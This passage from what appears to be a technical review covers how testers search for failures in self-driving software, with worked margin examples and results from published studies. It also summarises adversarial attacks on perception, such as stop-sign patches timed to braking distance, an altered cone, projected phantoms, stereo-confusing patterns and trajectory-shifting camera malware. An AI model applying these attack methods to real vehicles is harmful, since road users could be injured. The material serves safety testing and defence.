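| Failure probability | The chance that *m*(*x*) < 0 when *x* occurs with probability *p*(*x*) |

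Falsification needs no probabilities, so it can find failures that would almost never happen. The other tasks need an error model that assigns a probability to each sequence.

Consider a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a van stopped 40 metres ahead. The car brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it perceives the van, but perception misses the van for the first *t* seconds. In that time the car covers 15*t* metres, and it then needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. Its margin in metres is

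*m*(*t*) = 40 − 15*t* − 18.75 = 21.25 − 15*t*.

If perception misses the van for 1.0 second, the car stops 6.25 metres short of it. With a 1.5-second miss, the car would need another 1.25 metres to stop, so it hits the van at about 3.9 m/s.

A real planner has no such formula, so the tester has to run the simulator to test each value of *t*. Bisection finds the threshold in a few runs. The tester tries the midpoint between a safe value and an unsafe one, keeps the half that contains the threshold, and repeats.

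| Run | Van missed for | Margin | Threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 s | 2.50 m | 1.250 and 1.500 s |
| 2 | 1.375 s | 0.63 m | 1.375 and 1.500 s |
| 3 | 1.438 s | −0.31 m | 1.375 and 1.438 s |
| 4 | 1.406 s | 0.16 m | 1.406 and 1.438 s |

The true threshold is about 1.42 seconds. With a camera that takes ten frames a second, fourteen missed frames leave the car 25 centimetres from the van, and fifteen cause a crash.

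Bisection works here because a longer gap always makes the outcome worse. In traffic, the relationship between error and danger is often less consistent. At the intersection that Nascimento and colleagues simulated, removing or inventing the third crossing car made a collision less likely, so a search that assumed more error meant more danger could have moved in the wrong direction.

### Small perception errors that cause crashes

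Bisection is also the first stage of a method from the driving software company Five AI. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, wanted to know how good perception could look, by the usual measures, while the planner still crashed. They gave each sequence of perceived states a score by comparing it with the true scene, with 1 for perfect perception. The search then had to find

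the largest *α* for which some run with a perception score above *α* has a margin below zero.

The search begins by deleting one vehicle at a time from the perceived state for a whole run. If that causes a collision, bisection finds the latest time the deletion can start, and then the earliest time it can end, and still cause a crash. A random search then restores some of the missed detections and adds small errors to the vehicle's position and orientation, keeping a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes.

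Sadeghi and colleagues tried this in CARLA on two planners. One chooses its path by mathematical optimisation, and they tested it on an overtaking manoeuvre and two turns at a T-junction. The other uses the Intelligent Driver Model, and they tested it in two scenarios where it follows another vehicle. The table shows how many detections the planner had to lose before it crashed, based on searches that used a score with an extra penalty for long gaps.

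| Planner and scenario | Missed detections after bisection | Missed detections after random search | Average position error after random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation: overtaking a stationary vehicle | 63 | 2 | 0.21 m |
| Optimisation: left turn across traffic | 48 | 1 | 0.12 m |
| Optimisation: right turn | 70 | 6 | 0.14 m |
| Driver model: following at constant speed | 172 | 63 | 0.55 m |
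| Driver model: following a vehicle that overtakes | 69 | 35 | 0.05 m |

In the left turn, one missed detection and 383 slightly inaccurate ones were enough to cause a failure. The errors clustered around when the vehicles were close. Some shifted the other vehicle's reported position step by step, which misled the tracker.

Most of the error sequences from this version of the search scored higher than a leading detector did on any scene in a standard set of real recordings. This is partly because the simulated planner usually received perfect data on every vehicle not involved in the crash, whereas a real detector makes errors throughout a scene. Even so, a high average score does not guarantee safe driving.

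Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system until 100 random samples from a perception error model caused no collisions in any of the five scenarios. The search then found a crash in every scenario. Under the same error model, the crash-causing error sequences were fairly typical of the detector, but small random changes to them usually prevented the crash. Even if each sequence is typical, there may be so few of them that a real car would almost never encounter one. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of such sequences, so they could not show whether it was acceptably low.

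### Choosing faults with a Bayesian network

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier approach, which searches for the moment when a single wrong value does the most harm. In its example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s on a highway when another vehicle changes lane, cutting the car's spare stopping distance from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer avoid a crash. The car might well have recovered from the same fault with 20 metres to spare.

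Their tool, DriveFI, uses a margin called the safety potential,

*δ* = *d*ₛₐfₑ − *d*ₛₜₒₚ,

where *d*ₛₐfₑ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and *d*ₛₜₒₚ is how far it needs to stop. A fault is critical if *δ* is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

Jha and colleagues considered 41 types of fault, such as erasing an obstacle or setting the brake to zero. A driving scenario has 2,400 frames, which makes 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes each, simulating them all would take 615 days. DriveFI therefore predicts most of the outcomes with a Bayesian network, a statistical model in which arrows show which variables influence which others. It works as follows:

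1. Run the scenario without faults and record the software's variables at every frame.
2. Train the network on normal runs and on runs with random faults. Its arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, for example from perceived objects to the planned throttle and then to the car's speed.
3. For each frame and fault, set the corrupted variable to its false value, ignore whatever would normally determine it, and predict the car's motion at the next frame.
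4. Calculate *δ* from the prediction and keep the faults that bring it to zero or below.
5. Simulate only those faults.

Across three scenarios with Baidu's Apollo software, DriveFI selected 561 faults in under four hours. In simulation, 460 of them brought the car within a metre of an obstacle or took it out of its lane. These faults occurred in only 68 of 7,200 frames. One dangerous frame was the one in which the software first registered a pedestrian, where the worst fault was to delete the pedestrian from the software's picture of the road.

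Jha and colleagues report that 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no such hazard. The comparison somewhat overstates DriveFI's advantage because the random tests also used other kinds of fault, including 2,400 bit flips in the graphics processor of a different driving system, made by NVIDIA. If all 5,000 had come at random from the 295,200 faults that DriveFI considered, about eight should have been hazardous.

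The claimed speed-up of 3,690 times also needs adjusting. It compares four hours of selection with 615 days of simulation, but simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, and the 615 days cover only one of the three scenarios. With both corrections, the speed-up is about 760 times, not counting the runs needed to train the network.

Only some of these faults are deceptive inputs. The most common target, at 24% of the 561, was the throttle command, which comes after the planner has decided what to do. Another 15% changed the class of an obstacle after sensor fusion, which misleads the planner. DriveFI corrupts only one frame at a time, so it could not find the fifteen missed frames in the van example.

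### Adaptive stress testing

A search for deceptions that build up over many frames has to choose a sequence of errors. Adaptive stress testing (AST) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its choices to increase a numerical reward. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues developed AST to look for near-collisions in a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018).

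AST treats the test as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. The state *s* describes the simulated world at one moment. The agent's action *x* is the next disturbance, such as an error in the van's perceived position. The simulator runs the system under test for one step and produces the next state. The agent then receives a reward:

- *R*, a constant of zero or more, if the run has ended in a failure;
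- −*d*, if the run has ended without one, where *d* is the closest distance to a failure;
- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every other step, where *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of that disturbance in that state.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the step rewards favour likely sequences. The final reward steers the agent towards a failure, and *d* measures how close each unsuccessful run came to one. If the final reward for a failure is high enough compared with that for a near miss, the most likely failure has the highest possible total reward.

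Lee and colleagues had the agent choose the seeds that start the simulator's random number generator, so it does not need to see inside the simulator. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the search can return to a promising point and try a different continuation. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries branches with high rewards more often but still returns to neglected ones. They also ran two systems side by side to find failures that occur in one but not the other, which helps engineers check whether an update has introduced a new problem.

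*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The agent controlled both the pedestrian's movement and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A neural network agent found more probable collisions than tree search did, and it needed fewer simulation steps. However, collisions were easy to cause because the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

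The study by Warner and colleagues, from July 2026, was the first to use AST on a commercial driving planner. They compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). This method uses a diffusion model, which is a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data. DiFS starts with 500 random error sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trains the model on those and generates more, repeating the process until the sequences are dangerous enough. After training both methods, they evaluated each on 300 runs.

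| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The 94.6% measures how well the agent had learned to cause collisions, not the truck's crash rate. AST also did poorly at its stated aim of finding likely failures. If the logarithms are natural, the gap between −2,870 and −1,491 means a typical AST collision was about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than a typical DiFS collision.

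The reward helps to explain this. Warner and colleagues deducted 5,000 points if a run ended without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre of the closest distance. So an agent that causes a crash with very improbable errors, losing about 2,900 points, scores better than one that adds ordinary errors and lets the truck pass safely. In principle, the agent should then find more likely crashes, but it had only 1,000 training runs.

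AST also tended to find similar failures repeatedly, a problem called mode collapse. Warner and colleagues sorted 300 of its failures with principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, and identified three groups. Replaying the typical errors of each group caused collisions again, so an engineer could study three patterns instead of 300 runs. Because failures can repeat, a raw count can overstate how many different ones a search has found. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 failure scenarios of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

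Search can also find collisions that are not the planner's fault. In four of the nine collisions DiFS produced, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid them.

### How the error model determines the most likely failure

In the van example, the probability of a long run of misses depends heavily on *p*(*x*). Suppose the camera misses the van in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing fifteen frames in a row is 0.1¹⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. Now suppose the overall miss rate is still 10%, but each miss continues into the next frame with probability 0.9. The probability of missing fifteen in a row is then 0.1 × 0.9¹⁴, or about 2%.

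This can change which failure a search reports. Suppose a false distance reading would also cause the crash and has a probability of one in a million. Under the independent model, the false reading is by far the more likely cause, so engineers would work on distance measurement. If misses persist, they should work on detection instead.

The driving tests in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* support the same conclusion. When a car followed another vehicle, its success rate stopped improving once perception detected that vehicle about 75% of the time. Even with a lower detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short enough.

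Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, given the state. A tester can still represent persistent errors by recording in the state whether the perception system just missed the object. In the van example, this would raise the total log-probability of the fifteen misses from −34.5 to −3.8, giving the agent much less incentive to avoid them.

Warner and colleagues drew position errors from a bell curve that widens with distance. At 50 metres, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. They treat the curve as a specification, not a measurement of a real sensor, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But the specification covers only the size of the errors, not how long they last. A miscalibrated sensor could overestimate every distance by two metres for a whole journey. Under the bell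 curve, the probability of errors of at least two metres in the same direction for fifty steps in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

Errors with the same cause can sometimes reasonably be treated as independent. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception, considers a car that repeatedly gets an oncoming vehicle's position wrong, misjudges its speed and turns left in front of it. If rain causes the errors, the paper treats each one as independent, given that it is raining. Errors caused by mud on a lens are not independent, because the mud blocks the same part of the view until someone cleans it.

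### Estimating the probability of failure

Importance sampling estimates a small probability by making failures common and then correcting for it. The tester draws *N* error sequences from a distribution *q*, under which failures happen often, and gives each one a weight that reflects its real probability *p*. Corso and colleagues write the estimate as

*P̂* = (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*) over the runs that fail.

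In the van example with independent misses, the tester could raise the chance of a miss in each frame from 0.1 to 0.9. About 206 of every 1,000 runs would then contain fifteen misses in a row. Each of those runs has a weight of (0.1/0.9)¹⁵, or 4.86 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the estimate is 206 × 4.86 × 10⁻¹⁵ / 1,000, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A thousand runs are enough to estimate a probability that is too small to measure by random sampling in practice.

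That worked because the tester already knew what caused the crash. The ideal *q* would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but constructing it requires already knowing what the tester is trying to find out. If *q* almost never produces some kinds of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, and the results may not show it. An AST agent that has settled on one type of crash would therefore make a poor *q*. Warner and colleagues report the collisions they found, not a failure probability for the truck. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error bounds that hold for a limited number of runs.

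Subset simulation reaches a rare failure in stages. The tester runs 1,000 random sequences and finds the margin that separates the worst 10% from the rest, say 12 metres. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 sequences and keeps only the new ones with margins below 12 metres. The worst 10% of these set a lower threshold, and the process continues until the margin falls below zero. A failure with a probability of one in 100,000 takes five stages, because 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. This requires around 5,000 runs, but the sequences in each stage resemble one another, so they provide less information than independent ones.

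In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, practitioners say they already use methods like this one but struggle when a scenario has many variables. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) also reports that falsification struggles with many variables, and adds that rare-event methods often rely on simplified probability models, which can make the simulated traffic less realistic.

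### Tests written by language models

Language models have recently taken over part of test preparation. Yuan and Kurdahi's model, FaultGene, writes test programs from an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, including its type, timing and severity. During development, a second model compared videos of the results with tests that engineers had built by hand. Yuan and Kurdahi used the differences to correct the programs, then trained FaultGene on 600 corrected examples.

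On 200 new combinations of scenario and fault, 96% of its programs for a modular system compiled, and 93% of those ran successfully. Without the extra training, the figures were 68% and 81%. The extra training therefore raised the share of usable tests from about 55% to 89%. The order of difficulty of the manoeuvres was the same in the generated tests as in the handmade ones, though the numbers differed. When the system lost 10% of its camera frames, it completed 62% of overtaking manoeuvres in the generated tests and 55% in the handmade ones.

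The estimated 72-fold reduction in preparation time shortens a whole test campaign by much less. For 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs on real hardware, Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the total falls from 440 hours to 203, of which the runs take 200.

FaultGene needs an engineer to specify the fault. Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025), in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, used language models to derive part of that specification from written safety requirements. One requirement is that the vehicle must keep at least five metres from the vehicle ahead even if the speed data are uncertain. For this requirement, the model should select a fault in the speed sensor.

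OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best of the five models they tried. It reached an F1 score of 88% when separating 97 requirements about sensors from 37 about actuators such as brakes. An F1 score falls both when a model misses correct answers and when it gives wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 97.5% when choosing which one or two sensors to corrupt. Current models would probably do better.

An engineer still had to choose when the fault occurred, and this timing affected the results in tests on real vehicle electronics. A delayed accelerator-pedal signal did no harm during the first 120 seconds of a drive, but the same delay caused unacceptable changes in engine speed between 175 and 375 seconds. Unlike DriveFI and AST, neither system searches for the worst moment. A language model could propose the fault, and a search could then find its most dangerous timing.

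### What a search that finds nothing proves

Random trials without a failure set an upper limit on the failure probability. If the true probability is *P*, the chance of *N* clean runs is (1 − *P*)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when *P* is about 3/*N*, so testers can say with 95% confidence that *P* is below 3/*N*. The 2,000 clean truck runs support a limit of 0.15%, and the 100 clean samples per scenario that Sadeghi and colleagues drew support a limit of 3%. To show that fewer than one run in 100,000 fails, a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs. Hoeffding's inequality, the general formula that Corso and colleagues give, yields a looser limit of 3% after 2,000 clean runs.

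These limits hold only for the scenario, simulator and error model that produced the runs. If the error model treats persistent misses as independent, a million runs without a failure provide very little evidence about the real camera. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises published evaluations that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

A directed search that finds no failures doesn't support such a limit, because it doesn't draw inputs at their natural frequency. The search may also have been poor. When Warner and colleagues tuned AST, a learning rate of 0.0003 led to collisions in 96% of training runs and a rate of 0.001 in only 3%, although the truck's planner was the same. Finding no failures is more convincing if the same search, with the same settings, has found failures that engineers planted or already knew about.

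Testers can also measure coverage, or how thoroughly their runs fill the space of possible inputs. One measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest empty region between tested points. It is hard to compute for inputs with many variables. The isolated crashes that Sadeghi and colleagues found also suggest that even a small gap can contain a failure.

Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of a system has no failures of a given kind. But Lee and colleagues note that it is hard to apply to large, complex systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of it. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab list as an open question how sure anyone can be that a full driving system is safe when a search has found no failure.

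## Failures found in modular self-driving cars

A deceptive input can fool a self-driving car's detector without changing how the car drives. Suppose a sticker keeps the detector from recognizing a stop sign until the car is 30 metres away. The detector misses the sign in every frame before that, but a car that needs 20 metres to stop can still stop at the line. Researchers call the detector's mistakes a component-level effect. A system-level effect is a change in what the car does, such as running the stop sign.

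Most security studies of self-driving cars have tested only individual components. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers and drew from them 54 entries for attacks and nine for defences. Of these 63 entries, 90.5% included a test of a single component and 25.4% included a test of the whole driving system. For camera object detection, the most studied target, only 7.4% included a whole-system test. In a similar review of drone security, every attack study had tested the whole drone.

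*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers only attacks that changed a vehicle's behaviour. The researchers started with 9,748 papers published between January 2017 and January 2024 and kept 21, of which 18 concern cars and three concern drones. Thirteen of the 21 study attacks on perception, seven on end-to-end models, and one on prediction and planning. The review excluded papers that reported no system-level failure, so it can't show how often fooling a detector leaves the car's driving unchanged.

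### Stop signs that the detector missed but the car obeyed

Shen and colleagues tested three published attacks that hide stop signs from a camera. They ran the attacks in a simulator at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in nine combinations of light and weather. One attack hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car overrun the stop line only at 10 mph, and the other two attacks never made the car overrun it.

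This is mostly due to the tracker, which starts a track once the sign has appeared in a few consecutive frames and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. Until then, the planner keeps the stop in its plan. At 10 mph the car spends longer near the sign, so the attack lasted long enough for the tracker to delete the track.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed five altered stop signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the altered signs about 45% of the time. The researchers then ran a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller, and deleted the sign from its perceived state at the measured miss rates. Even so, in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none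 of the altered signs made the car overrun the line in any setting where it stopped reliably for an ordinary sign.

Even that 45% exaggerates the attacks' effect. The most successful sign had a miss rate of 71.2% with YOLO v2, an old detector. But YOLO v2 never detected an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres either, and its miss rate for the ordinary sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%.

The distance at which an attack works matters more than its average success rate. The table shows how often YOLO v5, a newer detector, missed an altered sign before and after Wang and colleagues redesigned the attack.

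| Distance to the sign | Missed, original attack | Missed, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |
| 35–40 m | 100% | 100% |

At 35 mph (56 km/h), the simulated car needed about 20 metres to stop. The original attack worked almost perfectly beyond 30 metres, where the car did not yet have to brake. Between 30 and 20 metres, a camera that takes 20 frames a second captures about 13 more frames of the sign, and the detector found the sign in most of them, which was enough to start a track in time.

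The redesigned attacks concentrate on the distances at which the car must decide whether to brake. They raised the average violation rate across the tested combinations from zero to about 70%. With YOLO v5, the car ran the stop sign in all ten runs at 35 mph, but in only one of ten at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment. A slower car can brake later, so the attack must also work at close range, where it is hard to fool the detector.

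Whether the original attacks fail also depends on the car's brakes and tracker, both of which Wang and colleagues varied in a further test at 35 mph. The original attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², it took about 36 metres to stop, and the same attack caused violations in up to half of the runs.

The simulation could hide some failures because it deletes the sign independently in each frame. Real misses tend to cluster, which would make them more likely to last until the tracker drops the sign. The original signs might therefore sometimes succeed on a real road.

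Wang and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one, so the result for stop signs does not extend to every object.

*RACF* (2026) measured how an attack's duration affected its success, using a small-scale car and a patch that hid a stop sign. The attack succeeded half the time when the patch was present for half a second, 90% of the time at one second, and every time at three seconds.

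### Braking for phantom objects

A false detection can take effect faster than a missed one. In the tracker settings that Wang and colleagues took from Apollo, four consecutive detections start a track and six consecutive misses delete it. Another tracker they tested deletes a track only after 40 misses. At ten frames a second, a phantom object could get its own track in 0.4 seconds, while hiding a real object from the second tracker would take four seconds.

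Cao, Xiao and colleagues described an early example, LiDAR spoofing, in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). According to the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the attackers aim lasers from one vehicle at another vehicle's LiDAR, creating false objects that make the target car brake suddenly or refuse to move. That review includes the study among its 21 system-level attacks, but the review by Shen and colleagues does not list it among the studies that tested a whole driving system.

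Ordinary light can also create phantoms. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), another of the 21 papers, Nassi and colleagues projected images of people and traffic signs onto roads and other flat surfaces, and cars responded to the images as if they were real.

Braking for a phantom obstacle is safe on an empty road but may cause a collision if another vehicle is close behind. A test that counts only collisions will therefore miss this failure unless it includes following traffic. Many studies count emergency braking separately for this reason, or because it is unpleasant for passengers and can injure them.

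Some phantom objects cause harm without making the car brake. *SlowTrack*, by Ma and colleagues, fills the perceived state with false objects to slow detection and tracking, so the planner receives its information too late. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues report that this led to crashes in 95% of cases.

### Driving into missed objects

A deception usually causes a collision only if it hides an object throughout the car's approach. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, hid a traffic cone this way by slightly changing its shape. The change alters both the camera image and the LiDAR points, whereas a sticker would mainly affect the image.

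In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo hit the altered cone in the middle of a single-lane road in all 100 runs. It had no collisions when an ordinary cone was in the same place.

The cone succeeded where the original stop signs failed, probably because it went undetected at all the relevant distances. In separate tests on recorded scenes, Apollo's camera and LiDAR detectors both missed it at more than 95% of the sampled positions between 5 and 35 metres. The tracker therefore had few detections to start a track from.

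Ordinary damage is unlikely to have the same effect. When Cao and colleagues dented cones at random by a similar amount, both detectors missed the cone in 8% of scenes, compared with 100% for the deliberately altered shape. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the car's detection software worked, but an altered toy car still went undetected about 75% of the time when they tested it on software they had not designed it to fool.

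The 100% collision rate applies to one road, one object and a car that detects obstacles with only cameras and LiDAR. Radar might have detected the cone, although plastic reflects radio waves weakly. Cao and colleagues say a separate emergency braking system might also prevent the collision, but cite a study in which such systems failed to avoid a crash 60% of the time.

### Misjudging distance

A car can detect an obstacle and still brake at the wrong time because it has the distance wrong. Stereo cameras are prone to a particular error of this kind. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and its software finds the same point in both images. The point's shift between the images, called its disparity, gives its distance:

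*Z* = *fB*/*d*,

where *Z* is the distance, *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the gap between the lenses and *d* is the disparity in pixels.

Repeating patterns make it hard to tell which points match. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, so that *Z* = 84/*d*. A fence 12 metres away has a disparity of 7 pixels. If its bars repeat every 3 pixels, the software could match each bar with its neighbour and get a disparity of 4 or 10 pixels instead. The fence would appear to be 21 or 8.4 metres away.

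In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit this ambiguity with simple repeating patterns. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three learned models, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

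The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem too close. In a real driving test, half a second of this deception was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

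Making an obstacle seem too far away would be more dangerous. In the fence example, the bar spacing and the true disparity grow in the same proportion as the car approaches. If the software keeps choosing the farther match, the fence always appears 1.75 times as far away as it is. The car in the earlier van example needs 18.75 metres to stop from 54 km/h. If it brakes only when the fence appears to be that far away, the fence is actually 10.7 metres away, and the car hits it at about 35 km/h.

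The University of Florida notes that striped fences and other regularly spaced objects can also cause this error, without any attacker. Engineers therefore have to account for confusing scenes as well as attacks, and check how a car behaves near real fences.

But repetition alone does not always fool a stereo camera. When *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 metres, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres. The size of the effect evidently depends on the pattern and the matching software, so one camera's result does not reliably predict another's.

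Other deceptions also defeat stereo cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered objects with a texture that made them blend into the background. In a full perception system, this led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which then reported a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. That experiment measured only depth, but a planner that used the reading would probably brake.

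### Misjudging another road user's path

A planner also depends on where other road users seem to be going. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) tested this in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* by running a program called RoboTack against Apollo in a simulator. RoboTack alters a car's camera images just enough to change an object's apparent path. It did not alter the data from the car's working LiDAR.

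RoboTack waits until a false path would be dangerous. If a vehicle is directly ahead, for example, the program makes that vehicle appear to leave the lane, so the self-driving car keeps its speed or accelerates. If a vehicle is parked at the roadside, the program makes it appear to pull out. A small neural network predicts how long the deception must last to cause harm.

| What the car wrongly perceives | Altered frames | Runs | Emergency braking | Crashes |
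|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead disappears | 48 | 101 | 53.5% | 31.7% |
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane | 65 | 185 | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Crossing pedestrian disappears | 14 | 144 | 94.4% | 82.6% |
| Crossing pedestrian moves out of the way | 32 | 138 | 97.8% | 84.1% |
| Parked vehicle pulls out | 48 | 148 | 94.6% | – |
| Pedestrian beside the lane steps into it | 24 | 135 | 78.5% | – |
| Random changes to random objects | 15–85 | 131 | 2.3% | 0% |

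Across the four crash scenarios, 52.6% of runs ended in a crash. The rate was 83% in runs involving pedestrians and 22% in runs involving vehicles. Crashes with pedestrians also took less time to cause, needing only 14 altered frames, or less than a second of video at the camera's 15 frames a second.

Apollo tracks objects with a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The deception exploits the filter's assumption that measurement errors average out to zero. If 16 independent errors are typically 0.4 metres in size, their average is typically only 0.1 metres. But if all 16 point in the same direction, the average remains 0.4 metres. RoboTack keeps each change within the detector's normal range of error but consistently pushes the object to one side, so the track drifts.

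The crash rates may include cars that would have stopped in time. The simulator stopped whenever the car came within four metres of an object, so the researchers counted a crash when the safety potential (the spare stopping distance used in DriveFI) fell to four metres. They also tested the random changes in a different scenario, with mixed traffic, so the large gap between random changes and RoboTack reflects the choice of situation as well as timing.

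A car can misjudge its own path too. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, one of the 21 papers in the taxonomy, Jing and colleagues put three white dots on a road where the lane markings had a gap. Cars mistook the dots for part of the markings and followed them into the opposite lane.

### Stopping and not starting again

A car may stop and stay stopped because of a false obstacle in the road or a traffic light that seems to be permanently red. Shen and colleagues call this mobility degradation. The stopped car may also block other traffic.

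Repeated observations protect a stationary car less than a moving one. As a car approaches a stop sign, its view changes in every frame, so an error at 30 metres may be gone at 20. A stationary car receives nearly the same image in each frame, so its software can make the same mistake for as long as the cause remains.

Tian and colleagues found that a camera fault can cause failures without an attacker. They simulated a fault in the camera's white balance, the setting that corrects for the colour of the lighting. When the image had a reddish tint, Apollo read a green traffic light as red, stopped at the intersection and held up traffic. When the image had a yellowish tint, Apollo read a yellow light as green and drove through.

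A small change in colour therefore produced opposite decisions, and a safety margin based on distance could miss both, because the stopped car stays far from everything and the car that runs the light may meet no traffic. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by counting four kinds of violation: a collision, blocking or interrupting another road user, speeding or running a red light, and failing to reach the destination.

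### When sensor fusion helps

Sensor fusion can prevent one kind of wrong decision by making another more likely. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of real objects, each have a 1% chance of detecting a phantom (an object that isn't there) at a given place, and make errors independently. If the car accepts an object when either sensor detects it, the chance of missing a real object falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a phantom rises to about 2%. If the car requires both sensors to agree, the chance of a phantom falls to 0.01%, but the chance of missing a real object rises to about 2%.

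Requiring both sensors to agree would therefore reject a phantom object that appears only in the LiDAR data, but the car would miss a pedestrian whenever one sensor failed to detect them. Accepting a detection from either sensor would avoid that miss but would also accept the phantom. Neither rule would catch the cone made by Cao and colleagues, because neither sensor detects it.

Real systems usually use each sensor for a different task, so the outcome depends on which sensor is faulty. Tian and colleagues tested Apollo with 24 camera and LiDAR faults, using 100 traffic scenarios for each. They counted a violation only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault. The table gives the average number of violations for some faults.

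| Fault | In the camera | In the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved out of position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | – |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Weak or missing laser beams | – | 60.8 |

Fusion compensated almost entirely for a tilted camera but hardly at all for a tilted LiDAR. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on LiDAR for the positions of obstacles and uses the camera mainly to identify them. The LiDAR therefore still puts a van in the right place when the camera tilts, but a tilted LiDAR gives the van a false position that a correct camera image can't fix.

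Camera faults became dangerous when they destroyed the outlines of objects, as a broken lens or severe blur does. Even then, violations tended to occur when something near the car changed speed or direction. Mist and dust soften the image but leave the outlines visible, so Apollo handled both well.

Tian and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of each fault, and the violations they counted range from a collision to a late arrival, so these numbers are not accident rates. A figure of 95 means that the search found a way for a tilted LiDAR to cause a violation in nearly every scenario, but this doesn't mean that nearly every tilted LiDAR would cause one.

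Tian and colleagues also conclude that Apollo tolerates an ageing LiDAR fairly well, because weak beams and noisy circuits caused fewer violations than other LiDAR faults. But those two faults still caused 61 and 51 violations, more than any camera fault. The researchers suggest that the system can adapt as a sensor slowly deteriorates, but they injected each fault into individual scenarios, which would not show adaptation over months of driving.

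RoboTack shows that manipulated camera data can also override correct LiDAR data. Its changes were small enough to pass as normal camera error, so the software had little basis for discounting the camera. Either a tilted LiDAR or a manipulated camera can therefore mislead the same driving system, even though it normally relies more on LiDAR for position.

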